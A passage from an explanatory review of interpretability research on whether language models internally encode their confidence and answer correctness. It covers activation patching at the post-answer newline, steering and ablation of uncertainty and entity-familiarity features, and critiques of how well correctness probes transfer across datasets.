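In a second test, the researchers took the newline state from an answer the model had rated low and inserted it into the run for another question, whose answer the model had rated high. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so inserting a state from another question doesn't by itself explain the change. The effect peaked at layer 26. The newline state therefore carries information that affects the model's confidence, although this could include how obscure the question is as well as how good the answer is.

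### Confidence stored in advance or computed on request

Kumaran and colleagues compare two explanations. In the first, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back from the colon at the question and answer. In the second, which they favour, the model has already computed its confidence at the newline and retrieves it later. They call this "cached retrieval", after the cache in which a computer stores results for later use.

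To test this, they blocked one token from attending to another across twelve consecutive layers. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, which left fewer tokens between the newline and the colon. The table shows how often the rating changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | About 10% | No clear peak |
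| Colon reading the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | No clear peak |
| Colon reading the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Information about the answer reaches the newline first and the colon several layers later. Blocking direct attention from the colon to the question and answer changes no more ratings than the control does. The researchers conclude that the model does not compute its confidence from scratch at the colon.

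This doesn't fully rule out that the model computes its confidence when asked. The tokens between the newline and the colon contain the request, and they can also attend to the question and answer. The model could compute the confidence at those tokens and pass it to the colon, and blocking only the colon would not reveal this.

It is also unclear how automatically the model forms the stored assessment. The test prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and its earlier answer, which may already lead it to review the answer. The model had also written its answers under a prompt that asked for a confidence rating. The experiments show that information relevant to confidence is present before the test prompt asks for a rating, but not that models assess every answer they write.

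### Whether confidence is a copy of token probability

The stored state could still simply record the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting the confidence rating from those tokens' log-probabilities. The average log-probability explained 8.4% of the variation in the ratings. Six summary statistics together, including the lowest value and the values for the first and last tokens, explained 10.0%. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

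They also patched the colon just before the answer, whose final state produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. Restoring the colon's activations recovered none of the confidence. This model's stated confidence is therefore not just a readout of the written answer's probability. But the six summaries omit the probabilities of alternative answers, so the newline could still hold a broader measure of uncertainty.

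Kumaran and colleagues call the stored signal a "richer" evaluation of the answer, but it is not a more accurate one. Stated confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

### Overlapping routes

Kumaran and colleagues describe storage at the newline as the main route but not the only one, and their results with the long prompt show why others must exist. With that prompt, blocking the colon from reading the newline had no effect, probably because the tokens in between had already picked up the information. Blocking every later token from reading the newline changed 20% of ratings.

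Blocking every later token from reading the last answer token changed 50% of the ratings. When the newline alone could still read that token, 20% changed. The newline can therefore carry much of the information by itself. But most ratings stay the same when the newline is cut off, so the model can also get the information elsewhere. These results show that the route through the newline works, but they are weaker evidence that it is the main one.

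Confidence is encoded even more redundantly in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. Restoring or swapping the newline's state changed the model's confidence, but replacing that state with an average did not. Probes predicted the confidence about as well from the end of the reasoning text as from the newline, so the model could presumably use that text instead.

### The same positions in error detection

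*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up led by Kumaran, tests whether the newline also matters when a model checks an answer. The model sees its own answer and replies "Y" or "N" to indicate whether it is correct. The measure is d′, which converts the rates at which the model accepts right and wrong answers to positions on a standard normal curve and takes the difference. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

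The researchers again replaced the answer's token vectors with averages and restored one state at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, this corruption lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss (0.80 of 1.08). The table gives the best layer for each token and the share of the lost d′ recovered there.

| Restored token | Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
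|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | Layer 15 (24%), about 100% recovered | Layer 10 (36%), 59% recovered |
| Newline after the answer | Layer 30 (48%), 74% recovered | Layer 15 (54%), 70% recovered |
| Last token of the prompt | Layer 35 (56%), 107% recovered | Layer 19 (68%), 103% recovered |

The order is the same in both models and fits the order found for stated confidence. But the newline's best layer in Gemma is 30 here and 25 for confidence, although the newline follows the same kind of question and answer in both prompts. This may be partly because later tokens attend to the newline at different layers in the two prompts. If so, the best layer to patch depends on more than where the model computes the assessment.

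As with confidence, the newline is one route among several. Replacing its state with an average did not impair error detection in either model.

In Qwen2.5-7B, corrupting the answer lowered d′, which measures how well the model separates right from wrong answers, only from 1.44 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that the model can still judge difficulty from the question alone. Some of what looks like checking an answer may be recognising a hard question.

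The newline's state also tracks the model's verdict more closely than whether the answer is correct. In Gemma, the score of a probe trained on this state to predict the "Y" or "N" correlated at 0.91 with the strength of that reply, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Gemma often misjudged its answers, accepting 68% of the wrong ones.

### How these depths compare with factual recall

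The table lists the depths for facts and judgements. Only rows for the same model are directly comparable, and even those may involve different tokens.

| Study | Model | What the patch restores | Token | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | A fact | Last token of the subject | 33% |
| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5–14 billion parameters | A fact | Last token of the subject | Early layers |
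| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | "Can you answer this?" | Tokens after the question | 71–75% |
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Qwen2.5-7B | "Is this correct?" | Newline after the answer | 54% |
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Qwen2.5-7B | "Is this correct?" | Last token of the prompt | 68% |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence | Newline after the answer | 40% |
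| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Gemma 3 27B | "Is this correct?" | Newline after the answer | 48% |

Qwen2.5-7B allows the closest comparison. Choe and colleagues tested it, so the gap between early recovery of facts and late recovery of the judgement occurs within one model. But the facts are recovered at the subject and the judgement at the end of the prompt. Rana found that at the end of the prompt, the answer to a factual question becomes readable in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, or 71% of depth. The judgement about whether the model can answer peaks at layer 20 or 21, and the judgement about a finished answer peaks at layer 19. The methods differ, since Rana read the states while the other two studies restored them. Still, three different kinds of reply become available within about two layers of one another, as one would expect if the model prepares whatever it is about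 to write at this depth.

None of these studies traces facts in Gemma 3 27B, so the 40% or 48% depth for its newline and the 33% depth for facts in GPT-2 XL come from different models as well as different tokens. The newline also comes after the answer, when the model has already recalled the fact, so its depth can't show whether recall comes before judgement within a single pass through the layers. Researchers could test this by tracing the same questions twice in one model, once for the answer and once for the judgement, and comparing the results at the same token.

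## Does the model use the signal? Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to a model's hidden states while the model runs, and ablation removes one. If d is a direction of length 1, such as a rescaled set of probe weights, the two edits to a hidden state h are

steering: h′ = h + α · d

ablation: h′ = h − (h · d) · d

where α sets the strength of the push. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Activation patching usually replaces a whole hidden state, while these edits change only the chosen direction, so they test more specifically whether the signal a probe reads also affects behaviour.

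Suppose a direction in a model's hidden states separates questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, and the model uses that direction to determine whether to answer. Steering the states towards "wrong" should then make the model refuse more often, and ablating the direction should make its refusals depend less on whether it would have answered correctly. Both tests can mislead, because a large push can create states that no ordinary prompt produces, and ablation may have no effect if the model has the same information elsewhere. The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. Ablation could change when the model refuses but leave its accuracy unchanged, because a signal that an answer is wrong need not help the model find the right one.

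### Suppressing features for uncertainty and error

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a list of many thousands. Researchers train it to use only a few of these directions, called features, at a time, so each feature often matches a recognisable concept.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied sparse autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). The models answered 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the four options (the entropy), and called the lowest quarter of questions confident and the highest quarter uncertain. Compared with confident right answers, pure uncertainty features were more active on uncertain right answers, pure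 incorrectness features on confident wrong answers, and mixed features on both.

To suppress a feature, they set it to zero at the last token of the prompt and left the rest of the state unchanged.

| Kind of feature | Found in Llama | Found in Gemma | Effect of suppression on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | Worst single feature costs 10.2 points in Llama (layer 31) and 8.7 in Gemma (late layers) |
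| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | Single features change it by −0.03 points on average in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 | A selected set raises it by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential, incorrectness features are inert and mixed features are harmful. The first claim holds only for some features. Of the 160 uncertainty features they tested in Llama, 63 did not lower accuracy when suppressed one at a time, and suppressing all 63 together barely changed it. The feature whose suppression lowers accuracy most is at layer 31, just before the output. Because they defined uncertainty by the output probabilities, a feature that helps set those probabilities will count as an uncertainty feature. Suppressing it would damage the answer whether or not the model represents its own uncertainty.

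The incorrectness features may be inert because many of them are false positives. Llama's sparse autoencoders have about 1.05 million features across all layers, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. At their threshold, roughly one unrelated feature in 40 would pass by chance. If 10,000 features were testable, that would produce about 250 false positives, close to the 255 features they found. Only 7.5% of these features kept their label when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy, and a classifier trained on them performed close to chance at predicting correctness.

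The mixed features are not harmful as a group either. The gain in Llama came from suppressing 55 features that had passed a screen for not lowering accuracy. When the researchers screened only for lower entropy, they suppressed 86 features and accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

Mixed features predict correctness. In Llama, a classifier that used them reached an AUROC of 0.749 at layer 16, and just three of them reached 0.787 at layer 18 (56% of depth). Output entropy alone scored higher, at 0.805. Patel and colleagues don't report the effect of suppressing only those three features, so the layer 18 result doesn't show whether the model uses them.

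### Features for known and unknown entities

The best-known steering result on self-knowledge comes from an older paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active at the last token of the name for one kind of entity but not the other. The best features in each layer separated the two kinds increasingly well up to about layer 9 (35% of depth), after which the separation levelled off. For steering, they chose a known-entity feature at layer 13 and an unknown-entity feature at layer 15.

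Adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss, but lowered refusals only slightly over the whole test. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state greatly reduced refusals, but this edit affects all layers at once, so the result doesn't show which layers matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity feature again raised refusals, but adding the known-entity feature did not lower them.

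Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts wrong answers to questions the model did not refuse. The feature, at layer 13 of 18 in the older Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73 just before the answer. This evidence is only predictive, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a similar steering effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The steering direction was the difference between the average states for well-known and unfamiliar Polish athletes at layer 30, about 63% of the way through the model. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Random directions of the same size produced garbled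 text and no refusals.

These pushes were at most about 40% of the state's length, while Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice the state's length. But Brzezinka applied them at every token, including the answer's tokens, so the result doesn't show that the model's own state at the end of the question controls the refusal.

Three other model families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, show that a model can encode a familiarity signal without acting on it. In the largest model Brzezinka tested from each family, a probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, yet none of the three refused once in 1,600 answers.

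### Testing the features at their ordinary values

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests the original Gemma features more strictly. Che and Li first reproduced the steering effect, which raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature, only at the name's last token, to a high value that still occurs on ordinary prompts. Refusals changed by 1.5 points (interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature far outside its ordinary range raised refusals by 12 points.

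They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the feature's value between them. If the feature controlled refusal, giving the known-entity question the unknown entity's value should make the model refuse as often as it does for unknown entities, and the reverse swap should lower refusals to the rate for known entities. They ran the same test on a direction computed as the difference between the model's average states for the two kinds of entity.

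| What they exchanged | Natural difference in refusals | Share produced | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | 27.7 points | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 27.7 points | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |

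Neither published feature has any effect that differs reliably from zero. The average differences have larger effects. In Llama, inserting the unknown entity's value is nearly enough to make the model refuse, but removing it has little effect, as one would expect if other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value has a larger effect than inserting it.

In another of their tests, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The state at the name therefore affects whether the model answers correctly, but this feature does not account for the effect.

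### Finding where a mistake is written

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors that occur at a single token. While working out a determinant or an integral, a model sometimes writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, and does everything else correctly. One such error made Qwen2.5-72B answer 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected these errors from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, replayed each solution up to the sign, and measured at every layer how strongly the state favoured the sign the model went on to write.

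In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The preference for correct signs peaked equally late, except in one model's determinants, and the same few layers wrote both correct and incorrect signs. In Llama-3.3-70B, these were layers 77 and 79 of 80. Most of the models also wrote the signs in simple subtractions this late, so these layers seem to be where a model prepares its next token, not where something goes wrong.

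The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction at those layers. The table shows the share of signs in determinants that changed at the highest steering strength.

| Sign the model had written | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus | 35% | 28% |
| Right minus | 95% | 42% |
| Wrong plus | 43% | 0% |
| Right plus | 0% | 0% |

In Qwen, the direction represents "minus" rather than "error", since subtracting it changed both correct and incorrect minus signs but no plus signs. Llama's results are mostly consistent with this, but subtracting the direction also changed 43% of the wrong plus signs, which should not happen with a pure minus direction. Copying in the average state from correct solutions fixed almost no errors in any model.

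Knowing the layer also wasn't enough to predict whether an edit would change the sign. Across models and tasks, the same edit flipped between 4% and 93% of wrong minus signs in the held-out data. Phi-4 had the latest and most consistent peaks, with 97% of determinant errors and all integral errors peaking in the last quarter of its layers, but the edit flipped only about 4% of its signs. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign, and together they give it a wide margin over the alternative.

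When layers share work in this way, ablating a single layer may also fail to reveal its role. In Llama, removing the sign direction from one layer at a time had little effect except at the last layers. Removing it from five layers at once lowered the written sign's lead by 4.3 logits in determinants and 7.1 in integrals.

### A difficulty direction that leaves behaviour unchanged

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict, from the prompt alone, how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B would write while reasoning. The paper treated this length as a measure of difficulty. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with the actual lengths.

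The researchers then used 60 other problems and pushed the model's prompt states at layer 15 two standard deviations along the difficulty direction. The reasoning length predicted by probes at later layers rose or fell by about 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, but the model's actual reasoning length did not change. The change in predictions is weak evidence that the push affected the model, because a change to a hidden state normally persists into later layers.

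The result suggests that a probe can read this direction but that the direction does not control how much the model reasons. However, if the logarithm is natural, a shift of 0.19 means reasoning only about 21% longer, and reasoning length varies so much that a test on 60 problems might not detect a change of that size. The probe also uses 20 to 50 directions at each layer, and the test moved only one of them.

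Steering can change how long a model reasons, despite the null result for difficulty. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified sparse-autoencoder features linked to uncertainty and reflection, which made reasoning 20.5% longer and raised benchmark scores by 2.2%.

### Why deleting one direction is not a test of necessity

Researchers often delete a probe's direction and, if performance holds up, conclude that the model did not need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this inference fails because the information is usually still there, and a newly trained probe will find it.

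Deleting a probe's direction may not remove the information the probe detects. Let y be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and suppose the model stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first number has the direction (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can use the second number and is right every time. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second. The information about y survives in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

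The example depends on which direction the probe finds. A probe that weighted both numbers equally would point along (1, 1), and deleting that direction would leave (0, 0). More generally, when a label has two values, deleting the direction of the difference between the two average states makes the averages equal, and a new logistic regression fitted to the same states then gives every state the same prediction. Logistic regression usually finds a different direction, so deleting the one it finds leaves part of the signal.

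Jiang's experiments used small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the bits so far contain an odd number of ones or how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 networks, a probe refitted after one direction was deleted came within 0.02 of its original accuracy. On the bracket task, deleting that direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though the refitted probe still scored 100%.

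The alternative is to erase a whole subspace:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.
4. Delete all these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

The comparison in the last step matters because deleting many directions harms a model whatever they encode. On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had reduced the accuracy above guessing by at most 4.9%. Erasing the subspace removed 94.5% of it in a four-layer transformer, while erasing random directions removed 0.1%. A direction can therefore be part of a representation the model needs even when deleting it alone has little effect.

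The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and erasing a large subspace may also remove other information the model needs. In pretrained models, the erasure was often incomplete even after 256 directions were removed. The method also doesn't identify the layer that performs the computation.

Jiang's layer sweep, which used single deletions, shows that the layer where a probe works best can be far from the layer where the model is most sensitive to losing the probe's direction. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth peaked at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the probe peaked at layer 22, and deletion did the most damage at layer 9.

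### Which layers have causal support

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers changed.

| Signal | Model and depth | Effect of changing it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity is familiar | Gemma-4-12B, 63% | Refusals move between 0% and 100% | Causal, under strong steering |
| Entity is familiar | Llama 3.1 8B, 47% | Ordinary values produce most of the difference in refusals, but removal does little | Causal: nearly sufficient |
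| Entity is familiar | Gemma 2 2B, 58% | Removing the average difference eliminates 61% of the difference in refusals | Causal: partly necessary |
| Sign about to be written | Five models, last quarter | 4% to 93% of wrong minus signs flip | Causal for the sign, right or wrong |
| Output uncertainty | Llama-3.1-8B, 97% | One feature costs 10 points of accuracy | Causal for the answer |
| Problem difficulty | Qwen3.5-4B, layer 15 | Reasoning length unchanged | Predictive |
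| Answer is correct | Llama-3.1-8B, 56% | None reported for these features alone | Predictive |

The causal evidence in the middle layers concerns whether the model recognises an entity and whether it refuses to answer. Recognition is related to correctness, but a model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong. Edits in the last layers change the token the model is about to write, whether that token is right or wrong. Patching has shown that states at about 40% of depth in Gemma 3 27B affect the model's stated confidence, which is different from correctness.

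The evidence that these layers encode the correctness of the model's own answer is still predictive rather than causal, as is the evidence for the four families of internal signals that Liu and colleagues mapped in Qwen3.5-9B. The null results for incorrectness features don't settle whether models use such a signal, because Patel and colleagues suppressed those features one at a time and measured accuracy and entropy on questions that gave the model no way to decline. A better test would be to erase the whole correctness subspace in the middle layers, confirm with a refitted probe that it is gone, and check whether the model still refuses or hedges more often on the questions it gets wrong.

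## Is the signal about correctness? Transfer between datasets and rival explanations

When a model makes an error, it usually knows little about the subject, its answers vary, and other models find the question hard too. A probe can predict such errors by detecting any of these conditions instead of correctness. A firmly held false belief separates these explanations. Suppose a model says every time, with high probability, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. A probe that detects correctness should score this answer as wrong, while probes that detect most of the other conditions would score it as right.

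| What the probe detects | How it scores "Chicago" | A result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Wrong | It separates firmly held errors from right answers that the model recalls just as strongly |
| Strength of recall | Right | It can't separate them, and it gives low scores to lucky guesses |
| Output consistency | Right | It gives high scores to stock answers, such as "politician" for any obscure person's occupation |
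| Question difficulty | Right, since most models know Obama's birthplace | Other models' results predict its scores, and it can't rank two attempts at the same question |
| Topic | Depends on the model's record on birthplaces | It fails within a single topic, or on topics outside its training data |

A probe may use several of these cues at once. Word-count baselines mainly test for topic, so a probe that beats them could still be detecting recall or consistency.

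### Recall and truth

The Chicago example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, who argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. (Their example of a true answer from the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He taught there.)

They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", as with Chicago. Otherwise they called it "unassociated", as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses that she was born in Portland. Llama made 1,406 associated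 and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC of different signals for separating each kind of error from Llama's correct answers.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
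| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes do well when the model has little to recall, but much worse when it recalls the wrong thing. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind. But it refused only 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among prompts it had answered correctly.

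The strongest reply is that 0.69 is still well above chance. The answer's probability and the subject's popularity don't help identify associated errors at all, so the hidden state seems to contain information that they don't. The best probe also used only the last layer, and other studies have often found middle layers more informative.

The way these errors were selected weakens that reply. By definition, an associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. If half of the correct answers fall below that average, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.75 just by treating above-average dependence as a sign of error. However, the probe on attention to the subject should detect this difference most directly, and it scored only 0.58. A fairer test would compare associated errors with correct answers that depend on the subject just as strongly. For now, recall strength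 explains most of what these probes detect, and it is unclear whether the rest concerns truth.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Training a model to predict its own accuracy might teach it to recognise firmly held errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option, and output consistency as

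consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives Chicago 0.97 and Honolulu and two other cities 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

The researchers fine-tuned each model together with a linear probe after the last layer to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. They tested the probe on topics left out of the training data. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the probe's prediction after training had a correlation of 0.73.

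Whether the prediction correlated more strongly with consistency or accuracy depended on the test questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predicted accuracy was high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, so training had not taught it to recognise errors like the Chicago example. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

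The difference probably comes from how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training data included both one-digit addition and multiplication by longer numbers. The medical test used separate subjects, such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The predictions also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

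Even the accuracy tracking need not involve recognising an error. Yax and colleagues compare it to an outside observer who has learned which kinds of question the model gets right. A model that has learned it often fails at long multiplication can predict failure on the next problem without checking its answer, which is closer to detecting topic or difficulty than correctness.

They then retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Predictions for science and medicine still followed consistency, but on arithmetic the advantage of accuracy over consistency shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. The researchers suggest that accuracy tracking may need information from later layers. However, fine-tuning can change only the layers below the probe, so moving the probe to the middle halves the number of layers that can learn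 the task. The comparison therefore shows what a model can be trained to encode by each depth, which may differ from what a frozen model encodes there.

### When the dataset gives the answer away

A probe may also fail to transfer because it has learned a quirk of how a dataset was made. For example, if a language model wrote all the wrong answers, a probe can detect that model's style. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of them supply ready-made right and wrong answers, including HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote the answer pairs.

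On HaluEval with Llama-3.3-70B, a baseline that compares only the words of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers' probe, DRIFT, which reads how the hidden state changes between layers at 60% to 85% of the model's depth, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

The drop is better evidence than the baseline. The baseline's printed formula measures how similar the wrong answer is to the reference answer, so it gives both answers in a pair the same score. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference, it uses the answer key, which probes aren't given. Either way, we can't tell from the 0.98 how well a text classifier without the key would do.

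DRIFT also transferred poorly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each dataset and tested it on the other five, and in 26 of the 30 combinations its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.60. Three other combinations, all tested on HaluBench, scored 0.31 to 0.35. Scores that low could arise if a stylistic feature correlated with errors in one dataset and with correct answers in another. But three of the six probes scored below 0.5 even on their own dataset, so they had no signal to transfer.

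The paper's conclusion that most detectors fail once these artefacts are gone is somewhat too strong. It states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, but its results list a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the type of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced both scored 0.91. The text puts the word baseline there near 0.50, but the results give 0.77, so the probes' advantage is smaller than the text implies.

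The way answers are labelled can also make a detector seem to detect correctness when it doesn't. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines studies that grade answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. These studies usually count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. If the reference is a single word, such as "Honolulu", an answer that contains it scores 2 / (answer length in words + 1). "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii" has seven words and scores 0.25, so it counts as wrong. A detector that only flags long answers as wrong will therefore look accurate.

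Replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge lowered many detector scores. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. Some detectors scored higher under the judge for Llama-3.1-8B. Eigenscore, which measures the spread of hidden states across sampled answers, correlated with answer length at 0.89 in Mistral. When the judge labeled the answers and the prompt included example answers, Eigenscore averaged 0.694 for Mistral, and answer length alone averaged 0.693.

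The detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* don't learn from labels, so the paper doesn't directly test trained probes. The risk of detecting answer length instead of correctness is arguably greater for probes, since training on ROUGE labels would reward them for learning length.

### New labels and a new reading point

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports a more positive result. The researchers sampled answers to TriviaQA questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word matched the answer's correctness. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so a short answer is followed by a matching word as often as a mismatched one, and length alone can't predict the label.

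They compared this with an ordinary probe that reads the end of the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Both were trained only on TriviaQA. The table shows their AUROC on TriviaQA and on two datasets not used in training.

| Model | Probe | Layer | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Added word | 14 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | End of answer | 13 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
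| Llama-3.2-3B | Added word | 14 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | End of answer | 12 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Added word | 20 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | End of answer | 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new probe transferred better in five of six cases, even though the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA itself in two of the three models. HaluEval is less of a problem here than in *PARALLAX*, because the models wrote their own answers. On PopQA, models often asked for clarification, which the grading counted as wrong, so part of the score may come from detecting these requests.

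The design doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the labels and the reading point changed together. The balanced labels may also fail to rule out answer length as an explanation. If short answers are usually right, a neural network can learn the rule "short with 'True', or long with 'False'". The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

Their linear probes provide a partial check, because a linear probe can't combine length with the added word unless the model's layers have already done so. The best linear method scored 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval, which suggests that the models represent whether the added word suits the answer. The word could suit the answer because the answer is true or merely because the model finds it plausible, in which case "Chicago" followed by "True" might look like a match.

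The probe trained at the added word did not always work elsewhere in the text. At the end of the answer, it scored 0.70 in Gemma but no better than chance in the other two models.

### Equal scores at four depths

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by how consistently a model repeats them and how much probability it gives their tokens. The error "Chicago" is high on both, so it counts as "entrenched". So do some stock answers, as when GPT-4o calls one obscure person after another a politician. Repeated sampling and token probability both miss entrenched errors, so Chauhan tested whether hidden states reveal more.

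The test used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Chauhan trained linear probes on the last token of the model's TriviaQA answers, then tested them on new TriviaQA answers and on responses to 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The model confidently made up an answer to 464 of the unanswerable questions. The other 36 responses counted as correct, presumably because the model declined to answer.

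| Layer | Depth | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on SelfAware (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) |
| 16 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.47 (0.38–0.57) |
| 24 | 75% | 0.70 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| 32 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.43 (0.33–0.52) |

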